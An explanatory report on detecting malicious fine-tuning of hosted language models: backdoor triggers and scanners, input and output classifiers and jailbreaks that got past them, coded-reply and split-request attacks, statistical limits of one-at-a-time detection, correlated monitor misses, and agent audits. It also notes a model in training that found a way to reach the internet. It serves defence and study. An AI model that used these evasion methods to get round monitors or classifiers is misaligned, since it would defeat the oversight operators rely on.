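A trigger can be an attitude or a combination of conditions, not just a fixed word or phrase. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built test models with several kinds of trigger. One model responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but not to the topic alone. Another gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Combined conditions are rarer than either part alone because, if two features each appear independently in 1% of test prompts,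 only 1 in 10,000 prompts will contain both.

The same researchers used 5,180 prompts, in 518 groups of ten, that Claude had written to cover ordinary requests broadly. They had also asked for a few groups on topics close to the triggers. Even so, for each of eight models with planted triggers, only 2 to 12 of the 518 groups were relevant to the hidden behaviour. A relevant prompt might not set off the behaviour, so the p in the coverage formula could be lower than the share of relevant groups.

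*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can alter a classifier so that no efficient test of inputs and outputs finds any difference from the original. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the training itself. A customer of a hosted service mainly controls the data, so the proof doesn't establish that a fine-tuning attack could be hidden this well.

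### Searching for the trigger

Testers would be very unlikely to guess an exact trigger. There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter strings, so 10,000 random guesses would have roughly a 1 in 21 million chance of including the right one.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found that backdoors, which are conditional behaviours planted in a model, can often be activated by partial or corrupted versions of their triggers. In some models, a single token from the original trigger was enough. This makes p larger than it would be if only the exact string worked, and means a search could succeed by finding an approximate version of the trigger.

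Microsoft built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers even when the hidden behaviour is unknown. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of its training data. It then tests short pieces of that text for signs of a trigger, such as a sudden drop in the randomness of the model's output, and returns a ranked list of candidates. The scanner needs the model's files, which the operator of a hosted model has.

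*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one prompt to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

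A sample of 13 clean models is too small to show that the false positive rate is low enough for a large service. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The method offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if an attacker has trained the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

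An operator can also narrow the search by basing tests on the customer's training data. The formatting instruction that exposed GPT-4o came from the style of its training examples, and someone writing a general test would have had little reason to include it.

### Honest customers whose models fail

An honest customer's model can fail a safety evaluation because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, as Stanford HAI notes. The customer then has to repair a problem that isn't visible in the data.

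Test results can also be inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the developer's model failed although an earlier one had passed, and the developer had reused the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. The reply advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job, which suggests a fault on OpenAI's side, but it didn't explain what had gone wrong.

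Some inconsistency in test results is likely even when nothing is broken. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 4% of the prompts in a category, and the operator blocks any model that gives them to more than 5% of the prompts tested. With 100 random prompts, the operator would block this model about 21% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, that would fall to about 5%. Longer tests therefore help honest customers whose models are just below the threshold, but do little to uncover a well-hidden trigger.

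Testing more categories also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an acceptable model had a 1% chance of failing each of 13 independent categories, it would have a 12% chance of failing at least one. Real categories overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, an operator that adds a category without adjusting its thresholds can expect to block more honest customers.

Letting customers retry would correct some of these mistakes, but it would also help attackers. A harmful model with a 20% chance of passing one test would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. An operator can reduce this risk by combining the results of repeated tests instead of accepting a model the first time it passes, and by keeping a record of failures across a customer's jobs.

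## Classifiers on prompts and replies

Once a fine-tuned model is in use, the operator can examine the prompts that the customer sends, whereas in a safety evaluation it has to guess them. An input classifier scores each prompt before the model answers. An output classifier scores the reply while the model is writing it, and an exchange classifier scores the reply together with the prompt. Each can stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user.

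### How to train a classifier

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are probably the strongest that any company has described in detail. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are named after a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics written in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

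Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used a language model without safety training to turn this list into training data. The model wrote prompts on both kinds of topic, along with harmful and harmless replies. To train the classifier on the same content in many forms, the researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also added ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

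The output classifier gives a new score after every token. The score pₜ is its estimate, after token t, of the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The main part of the training loss for a reply of T tokens is:

−Σₜ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)]

Here y is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss if the reply is harmful and about 2.3 if it is harmless. Training therefore pushes the classifier to raise its score early in harmful replies but not in harmless ones.

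In use, the system stops the reply as soon as the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. With very strict thresholds, an early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

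After a classifier flags a reply, the system still has to stop it. During tests of the prototype, a software error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after a reply was flagged. One tester who appeared to have broken the classifiers had actually benefited from this error.

### How well Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. About 183 actively took part, and the researchers estimate they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports described a method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model.

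The prototype refused too many honest users to be practical, so the researchers built a less strict version and tested it on automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The new version cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic later said participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

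Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Separate input and output classifiers have trouble detecting either attack because neither classifier processes the whole exchange. The researchers therefore switched to an exchange classifier, then reduced the compute it needed by splitting the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

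In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of its text. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 it protects. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The table compares the four designs. A serious attack is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

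| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Serious attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier in two stages | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1% for Claude Opus 4, which removes most of the financial reason for leaving a model unguarded. The gain in security is less certain, because testers found only one serious attack on the final system in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have been expected to find about four, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for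 the two-stage version without the probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of work.

The 0.05% refusal rate is an average across all kinds of requests, measured over a month in which the system scored real Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the scores. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A chemical company that fine-tunes a model for its own laboratory should therefore expect more refusals than an insurer.

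### OpenAI's blocking and monitoring

OpenAI also screens in two steps. For topics such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content, and a reasoning model then checks it against a detailed policy. OpenAI's first step selects content by topic, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack.

OpenAI's guide describes increasingly severe restrictions on GPT-5, which currently apply to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. The company may hold back a streamed reply while it runs further checks, and send nothing if the reply fails them. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue, usually after seven days. If the organisation labels its users with identifiers, OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole organisation, though it says it can't currently reverse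 such a block.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a wider account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can limit the damage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that for released models, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own training, on classifiers, and on investigations after the fact. The classifiers are meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI agents and human reviewers then look for customers who misuse the models, and can combine evidence from several accounts.

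OpenAI also said that it now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Monitoring can find repeated misuse, but it is slower than blocking, so an attacker who wanted the answer to one dangerous question would have it before anyone responded. In September, OpenAI's monitors took up to 15 minutes to detect that a model in training had found a way to reach the internet. A person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours.

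Monitoring can also require much more computing than Anthropic's classifiers do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the added computing for one new OpenAI system at about 20%. That system monitors the company's most capable models themselves, during training and when they use tools, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

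### Whether they cover fine-tuned models

Microsoft gives the clearest answer, because its real-time content filters can also screen fine-tuned models. But those filters check for the same four kinds of harm as its scan of training data, and recognising a subtle question about weapons is a different task. Microsoft also lets some customers change the filters.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It has promised to monitor how customers use their fine-tuned models, but its guide to real-time blocking describes checks on GPT-5, a newer model than any it offers for fine-tuning. The guide refers customers to a separate page for the safety of fine-tuned models. The November statement is about OpenAI's most capable models, which customers can't fine-tune. These documents don't establish that every fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model has the protection OpenAI describes for its newest models.

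Anthropic's published tests used versions of Claude that the company had trained itself. Attackers could write any prompt they liked but couldn't change the model. The low rates of successful attack are therefore good evidence about jailbreaks but provide little evidence about fine-tuning attacks.

An operator faces no technical obstacle to extending a text classifier to fine-tuned models. It already handles every prompt and reply, so it can send them to the same classifier whichever model produced the reply.

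### Why fine-tuning leaves the classifier intact

A fine-tuning job changes the model's weights from θ to θ + Δθ. A text classifier has its own weights and works only from the prompt x and the reply y. If s(x, y) is its score and τ its threshold, it blocks the reply whenever:

s(x, y) > τ

This rule doesn't depend on the model's weights θ or the fine-tuning change Δθ, so the classifier gives plain instructions for making a nerve agent the same score whether the original or the fine-tuned model wrote them. An attacker who has only trained away the model's refusals still has to get past the classifier, and a customer can't accidentally weaken the classifier by fine-tuning the model.

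Sharma and colleagues measured how much this protection depends on the guarded model. They ran a random sample of prompts from their bounty programme against different combinations of safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

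In that test, removing the model's safety training would have made little difference as long as the classifiers were working. The result probably understates the value of safety training in general, because the testers often reworded their questions until they seemed harmless. Still, it suggests that an operator with good classifiers could tolerate a model that refuses somewhat less often after fine-tuning, at least on the topics those classifiers cover.

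Anthropic's least compute-intensive design has less of this independence because its first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, which fine-tuning can change. If the probe gives a dangerous exchange a low score, the text classifier never examines it. An operator would have to retest the probe after each fine-tuning job or send all traffic to the text classifier, which would then process about 18 times as much as it does now.

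### What the model has learned and the classifier hasn't

The classifier's independence is also its main weakness. Fine-tuning can teach the model something new, and the classifier doesn't learn it.

Models trained by honest customers can also give replies that a classifier can't interpret. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model on thousands of repair notes full of internal part codes. A technician asks about a fault, and the model replies that the K7 should go in before the R2. The technician understands this, but the classifier can't tell what the parts are. It will probably let the reply through because nothing in it looks dangerous.

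Suppose a second customer's model produced the same exchange, but K7 and R2 stood for something dangerous. A classifier that reads only the exchange must give both cases the same score. If it allows both, it misses the attack, and if it blocks both, it stops the manufacturer from repairing machines. Moving the threshold can't solve this, because the difference between the two cases is in the training data.

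In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker has to explain what they want in the prompt, where a classifier can detect it. Anthropic therefore trains its input classifier to block prompts meant to set up a coded conversation. After a fine-tuning attack, the prompt may no longer have to include that explanation. Classifiers failed to detect the attack on GPT-4 in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*. *Invisible Safety Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, found that a fine-tuned model can still appear safe to people reading its conversations while it produces harmful content.

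Jailbreaks that avoid classifiers also tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% with two such jailbreaks. This loss helps protect the operator, because a less capable model gives poorer instructions. But an operator can't count on this after fine-tuning, because the model may have been trained on a task it would otherwise do badly.

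If a model learns a way past the classifier during fine-tuning, the same method would also work repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of their classifiers with a dangerous project that needs many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if the classifier can't interpret a fine-tuned model's replies, the steps aren't independent, and an attacker who gets one answer through can probably get all ten.

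Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model's replies harder to judge. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), two language models independently judged whether answers complied with harmful requests. They agreed on 98.7% of answers from a set of original models and their LoRA versions, but on only 93.3% of answers from fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent. The judges were general-purpose models following a written prompt, so a purpose-built classifier might do better.

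A larger classifier would help with some of these problems. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks and did better on kinds that weren't in their training data. But a classifier of any size would still need information about what K7 means to a particular customer, which the operator could provide by giving it examples from the customer's dataset. This should work well for the manufacturer, whose repair notes explain the parts, but less reliably against an attacker, who wrote the dataset and had good reason to omit or falsify the explanation.

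### Letting the fine-tuned model judge itself

The fine-tuned model has certainly learned from the whole dataset, so the operator could show it each finished exchange and ask whether the reply was harmful. When researchers tried this with the fine-tuned GPT-4, it recognised harmful replies that the original model missed.

Self-judgement works as a safeguard only if the fine-tuned model both understands the exchange and reports honestly on it. The GPT-4 result supports the first condition but gives much less support to the second, because the attack wasn't necessarily designed with this check in mind. The attacker chooses the fine-tuning data, so an attacker who expected the check could try to corrupt the model's verdicts as well as its answers. The customer's data would not alter a separate classifier in this way.

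Self-judgement can fail without an attacker, too. A model that an insurer has trained to summarise claims may summarise a conversation instead of judging it. A model that has become more willing to answer dangerous questions may also have become worse at recognising them. The operator could test the model's judgement on exchanges whose correct verdicts are known, but a model that behaves differently under certain conditions might pass that test and still give false verdicts on the attacker's conversations.

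A "harmful" verdict from the fine-tuned model deserves more trust than a "harmless" one, because an attacker has a strong reason to make the model label harmful exchanges harmless and little reason to make it do the opposite. If the model labels an exchange harmful and the independent classifier doesn't, the model may have learned something the classifier hasn't, and the operator has good grounds to investigate the customer's data. A "harmless" verdict gives the operator almost no information, so the operator should still block the reply if the independent classifier flags it.

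## The limit of judging samples one at a time

If no single training example or conversation contains any sign of an attack, a classifier that reads them one at a time can't find it, however capable the classifier is.

### What counts as pointwise detection

Pointwise detection judges each training example or conversation on its own. Dataset inspection is usually pointwise, because the content classifier scores each example separately. Classifiers that screen replies are also pointwise, because their score s(x, y) depends on one prompt and one reply. Egler and colleagues put safety evaluations in the same group, since a grader normally judges each test reply separately.

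Counting the flags afterwards doesn't help if the classifier flags an attacker's examples no more often than an honest customer's.

An operator can also give the classifier more input at once, such as a whole conversation instead of one reply. This helps if the harm is visible within a conversation, but a classifier that judges each conversation separately is still pointwise and can't detect harm that only appears across several.

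### The argument

The case against pointwise detection has three premises:

1. A pointwise detector's verdict depends only on the sample it is judging.
2. Such a detector can separate two sources only as far as their single samples differ.
3. An attack can consist of samples that, taken singly, follow the same distribution as ordinary ones.

If all three are true, pointwise detection does no better than chance against such an attack. The first is true by definition, and the second is a theorem.

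Let P be the distribution of ordinary samples and Q the distribution of an attacker's samples. A detector flags some set A of possible samples, so its false positive rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set. The gap between the detector's two rates can't exceed it:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

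For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have a total variation distance of 0.1. The best way to detect the biased coin from a single toss is to flag heads. This catches the biased coin 60% of the time and wrongly flags the fair one 50% of the time, a gap of 0.1, which equals the total variation distance. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, point out that the best possible detector always reaches this limit, so the bound can't be tightened.

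If the distance is 0.02 and the operator accepts a 1% false positive rate, the detector can catch at most 3% of the attacker's samples. If the distance is zero, it catches 1%, the same as flagging 1% of samples at random.

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves the same bound for monitors that check one message at a time. It also distinguishes between samples that contain nothing harmful and samples that statistically match ordinary traffic. A sample with no harmful content may still differ statistically from ordinary traffic, and a good detector can use that difference. Detection is impossible only when the distance is zero, meaning that the samples match ordinary traffic statistically.

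In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed on OpenAI's service that a fine-tuning attack made up of individually benign samples can obtain answers to harmful multiple-choice questions. They recommend that researchers focus on defences that consider several samples together.

### What pairs of coins reveal

Suppose two fair coins always land the same way. Each lands heads half the time, so a detector given only one coin's results can't distinguish it from any other fair coin. It needs both coins' results to check whether they match.

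Two unrelated coins match half the time, so one matching pair is weak evidence that the coins are linked. The chance that m pairs of unrelated coins all match is 2⁻ᵐ, which for seven pairs is 1 in 128. Linked coins always match, so a detector that raises an alarm only when all seven pairs match will always catch them, with a false alarm rate of about 0.8%.

This assumes that the detector knows which coins to compare. If it has to search through K possible relations, each of which would hold by chance with probability 2⁻ᵐ, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most K × 2⁻ᵐ. To keep this below 1%, the detector needs:

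m ≥ log₂(100 × K)

| Possible relations to search | Pairs needed for a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 37 |

With a million relations and 27 pairs, the false alarm rate is about 0.75%. Searching a thousand times as many relations takes only ten more pairs to keep the rate about the same, so a fairly small dataset can expose a perfect relation.

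Weaker relations take more data to detect. If linked coins match 60% of the time instead of always, the total variation distance between a linked pair and an unrelated pair is 0.1. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of independent samples needed grows with 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one sample. Detecting a 60% match therefore takes hundreds of pairs, and detecting a 51% match takes tens of thousands.

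The search can also become impractical. Among 1,000 coins there are about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly, but about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. If one of these groups always showed an even number of heads, 85 rounds of tosses would contain enough information to identify it, but checking every group at a billion per second would take about eight million years.

A shortcut may exist if the relations between samples have a simple structure. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, study harmful projects that an attacker splits into innocent-looking requests. They prove that a defender who can only ask whether particular sequences are malicious may need exponentially many queries to recognise a request that completes such a project. They stress that this doesn't make the problem hard to learn in general, because a defender with labelled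 examples may be able to learn the pattern efficiently.

### When the relation is not on the list

A detector that compares many samples can find only the relations it tests for. Suppose each sample is a long row of fair coin flips, and the 20th flip in one row always matches the 20th in the next. A test that compares only the first ten flips will miss the match, no matter how many rows it checks. The operator could extend the test to 20 flips, but the relation might then involve the 30th.

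Zhang (2016), in *BET on Independence*, proves a general version of this for pairs of numbers. For any test with a fixed number of observations, some strong relation exists that the test detects barely more often than it raises false alarms. In one of Zhang's simulations, many standard tests failed to detect a relation between two quantities even with 20,000 observations, although the pattern was visible in a plot of the data.

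Zhang proposes writing each number in binary, so that each digit is like a coin flip, and testing the digits down to a chosen depth. At any fixed depth the list of relations is finite, and a test can reliably detect all of them. The test can still miss relations at greater depths.

Comparing samples therefore removes the limit of judging them one at a time, but it doesn't guarantee detection. The operator of a fine-tuning service has an advantage over a statistician with only the data, because the attack works only if the model learns the relation from that same dataset. This probably rules out many of the relations that would be hardest to find. The operator can also test what the fine-tuned model learned.

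### Do real attacks match ordinary data exactly?

Steganography, the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking material, can in theory be undetectable. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* constructs schemes in which material with a hidden message has exactly the same distribution as material without one, so no statistical test can reliably detect the message. The length of the hidden message can still grow roughly in proportion to the amount of material.

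The basic result assumes that ordinary material is drawn independently from one distribution. A fine-tuning service has no such simple standard, because its customers upload data as varied as insurance claims, repair notes and protein sequences. An attacker can't see most of this data and can only estimate what an ordinary file looks like, so the attacker's samples will almost certainly differ slightly from ordinary ones.

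An operator could still detect a small difference by testing many samples together. If the distance is 0.01 per sample, the formula from Chakraborty and colleagues suggests that the operator needs on the order of 10,000 independent samples, and some fine-tuning files are that large. But the best possible detector compares how probable the data is under the honest and attacker distributions, and the operator doesn't know the attacker's distribution in advance. Honest customers also differ from one another by much more than 0.01, so a test sensitive enough to detect the attacker would also flag the insurer and the biology company.

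How closely an attack has to match ordinary data also depends on what the operator knows. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that filters given a full description of the attack stopped reconstructions of Davies and colleagues' datasets, but didn't reliably stop the study's own data. Davies and colleagues' datasets were therefore hard to recognise without that description, which is weaker than an exact statistical match with ordinary data. An exact match, the zero-distance case, is best treated as a limit that a well-disguised attack can approach.

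### How much can ordinary-looking samples carry?

One toss of a fair coin can carry one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If the coin has to land heads 99% of the time, each toss can carry only about 0.08 bits, because nearly every toss must be heads whatever the message.

Text from a language model often resembles the biased coin. According to *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026), models often concentrate next-token probability on a few choices, so many tokens leave little room for hidden information.

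This matters less for short answers. Choosing among four options takes two bits, or about 25 tosses of the 99% coin. A page of detailed instructions contains thousands of bits, which would take tens of thousands of tosses. The multiple-choice results on OpenAI's service are therefore good evidence that short answers can get through, but weaker evidence that long technical instructions can.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) analyses attackers who piece together harmful knowledge from many acceptable replies. It shows that if each reply can leak at most ε, then k replies can leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between replies. A limit that seems strict for one reply may therefore allow a serious leak over thousands.

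### The cost of refusing ordinary requests

The operator could refuse some requests that look ordinary but might be part of an attack. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender who considers only the current prompt can't do this without also refusing some honest users. They define an ambiguous request as one that is useful to answer in an honest conversation but would complete a harmful project in another. As with the part codes in the repair notes, the defender sees the same words in both cases, so it must answer with the same probability in both. If it answers 30% of the time, it fails against the attacker 30% of the time, and it can guarantee no failures only by never answering such requests.

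This doesn't make every honest conversation useless, because only ambiguous requests are affected. The cost depends on how common they are.

Reading the last few prompts as well doesn't always solve the problem, since the prompt that reveals the purpose may have come earlier. La Malfa and colleagues show that a running record of the conversation can be enough under certain conditions, but an exact record may need exponentially many states. Thirty bits of memory can represent about a billion states, so working out which states are dangerous is likely to be harder than storing them.

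Glukhov and colleagues propose a different defence, which sometimes returns an empty reply, at a rate chosen to limit how much harmful information leaks. If the operator wants to cut the worst-case leakage to a tenth, the model can answer only a tenth of the time, so its expected usefulness also falls to a tenth. An operator could accept that for a few narrow topics, but it would be much harder to justify when the attack looks like ordinary business and the operator can't tell which topics to restrict.

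### Why adding layers may not help

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. The benefit of multiple layers depends on their failing independently.

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 8 times in 1,000. If a shared weakness makes them miss the same attacks, the joint miss rate is still 20%, or 200 in 1,000.

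Most real checks fall between these extremes. For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 20%, their joint miss rate is 4% + ρ × 16%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the joint miss rate from 4% to 8%.

Yang (*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, 2026) measured how often two checks miss the same dangerous actions, using 560 actions that AI agents might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. If the judges' errors were independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. Pairing a judge with fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% were missed by both the judge and the rules,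 close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Using models from different developers doesn't achieve the same thing. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models accepted false claims, and trained probes to read the models' judgements from their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

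Adding monitors can let more harmful requests through if the operator has to keep the overall false positive rate fixed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more mildly. At a 1% false positive rate, the best single monitor missed 153. All seven together missed 184 at the same overall rate, because each had to flag fewer requests to stay within the limit. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne attributes this to the monitors' shared reliance on explicit wording as a sign of harm.

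Some of this overlap may exist because certain cases are hard for every check. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on how it is measured. The cause of the overlap matters for designing better checks, but it doesn't change which attacks get through.

An operator therefore has to test the layers together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a stack of seven safeguards and found that estimates based on testing each one separately understated how many attacks got through. The estimated rate of false refusals was also too low, at 60%, while the complete stack wrongly refused 83% of the test requests. The main model in these experiments was Vicuna-7B, which is old and weakly protected, so the size of the error may differ on a modern service.

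None of these experiments tested dataset inspection alongside a reply classifier on a fine-tuning service. But if every training example and every conversation matches ordinary data, each check will flag the attacker's samples only as often as an honest customer's, however well it is engineered. Adding a third check that judges samples one at a time raises both rates together.

Yang's fixed rules show that a different kind of check can help, but nobody tried to evade them in the tests. Yang acknowledges that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in one outside set of examples. To reduce a blind spot that all pointwise checks share, an operator needs a check that uses information those checks lack, such as how the training examples relate to one another or how training on them changed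 the model.

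## Auditing the whole fine-tuning job

A whole-job audit examines the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model together. It can use relations between training examples that checks on individual examples ignore, and test whether the model learned them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Homeopathic Learning* that looking at training examples one at a time is an unreliable way to predict what a model will learn.

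A skilled person could carry out such an audit, but a large service runs far too many jobs to check each one by hand. In October 2025, Egler and colleagues used an AI agent instead, a language model that uses tools over many steps and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Their design builds on agents that Anthropic had made earlier that year to look for hidden behaviour in its own models. Those agents had to find out what was wrong with a model already known to have a problem. Most fine-tuning jobs are legitimate, so an agent that audits them also has to recognise when nothing is wrong.

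### How the agent works

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with written instructions but no extra training. It could use six tools:

- reading single examples from the dataset
- a summary of the whole dataset, for which a smaller model reads 100 examples at a time and copies out anything suspicious
- sending the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models
- a standard benchmark of requests for harmful help
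- an adapted version of that benchmark
- writing and running short programs

This audit differs from an ordinary safety evaluation mainly because the agent adapts the tests. It reads some of the training data, guesses what might bring out harmful behaviour, and adjusts the benchmark accordingly. It can change the system prompt, add a phrase to every prompt, or rewrite the prompts in the style of the training examples. If the model's replies are in an unusual form, the agent can convert them into plain text before a grader judges them.

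In one audit, a fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 6.3% of the standard prompts, which was about normal for an unmodified model. When the agent added a cue it had found in the training data, the rate rose to 40.3%. At that rate, ten prompts with the cue have a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful reply.

The original model serves as a control. In another audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to 51.0% of adapted prompts, while the original model did so for 5.3% of the same prompts. The agent could therefore attribute most of the harmful replies to the fine-tuning rather than the wording of the prompts.

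This approach also helps with the manufacturer's part codes, which a reply classifier can't interpret. An agent can look through the repair notes, find that K7 is a valve, and ask the model about it. If the notes never explain K7, the agent can still test how the model responds to the code.

The agent finishes by writing a report and assigning a risk score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means the model behaved safely throughout, and a score of 9 or 10 means severe and systematic failures.

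### The experiment and its results

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks and five legitimate jobs. They had run all thirteen on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Two attacks made the model obey harmful requests when it was given particular standing instructions, two used coded text, and one mixed a few harmful examples into a large file of ordinary ones. The other three used emergent misalignment, a version of it activated by a trigger, and subliminal learning.

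A cautious operator might find three of the five legitimate jobs suspicious. One taught the model to link protein sequences with diseases, one used texts in Kashmiri, and one contained insecure code for teaching. The other two used Alpaca and HelpSteer, which are similar public datasets.

OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a harmless dataset. In the attack that added a few harmful examples to HelpSteer data, it flagged none of the harmful ones.

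For each set of tools, the agent audited each of the 13 jobs 20 times, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of legitimate jobs. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits altogether. The table shows the share of attack audits in which the agent flagged the job, at three false positive rates. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
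|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
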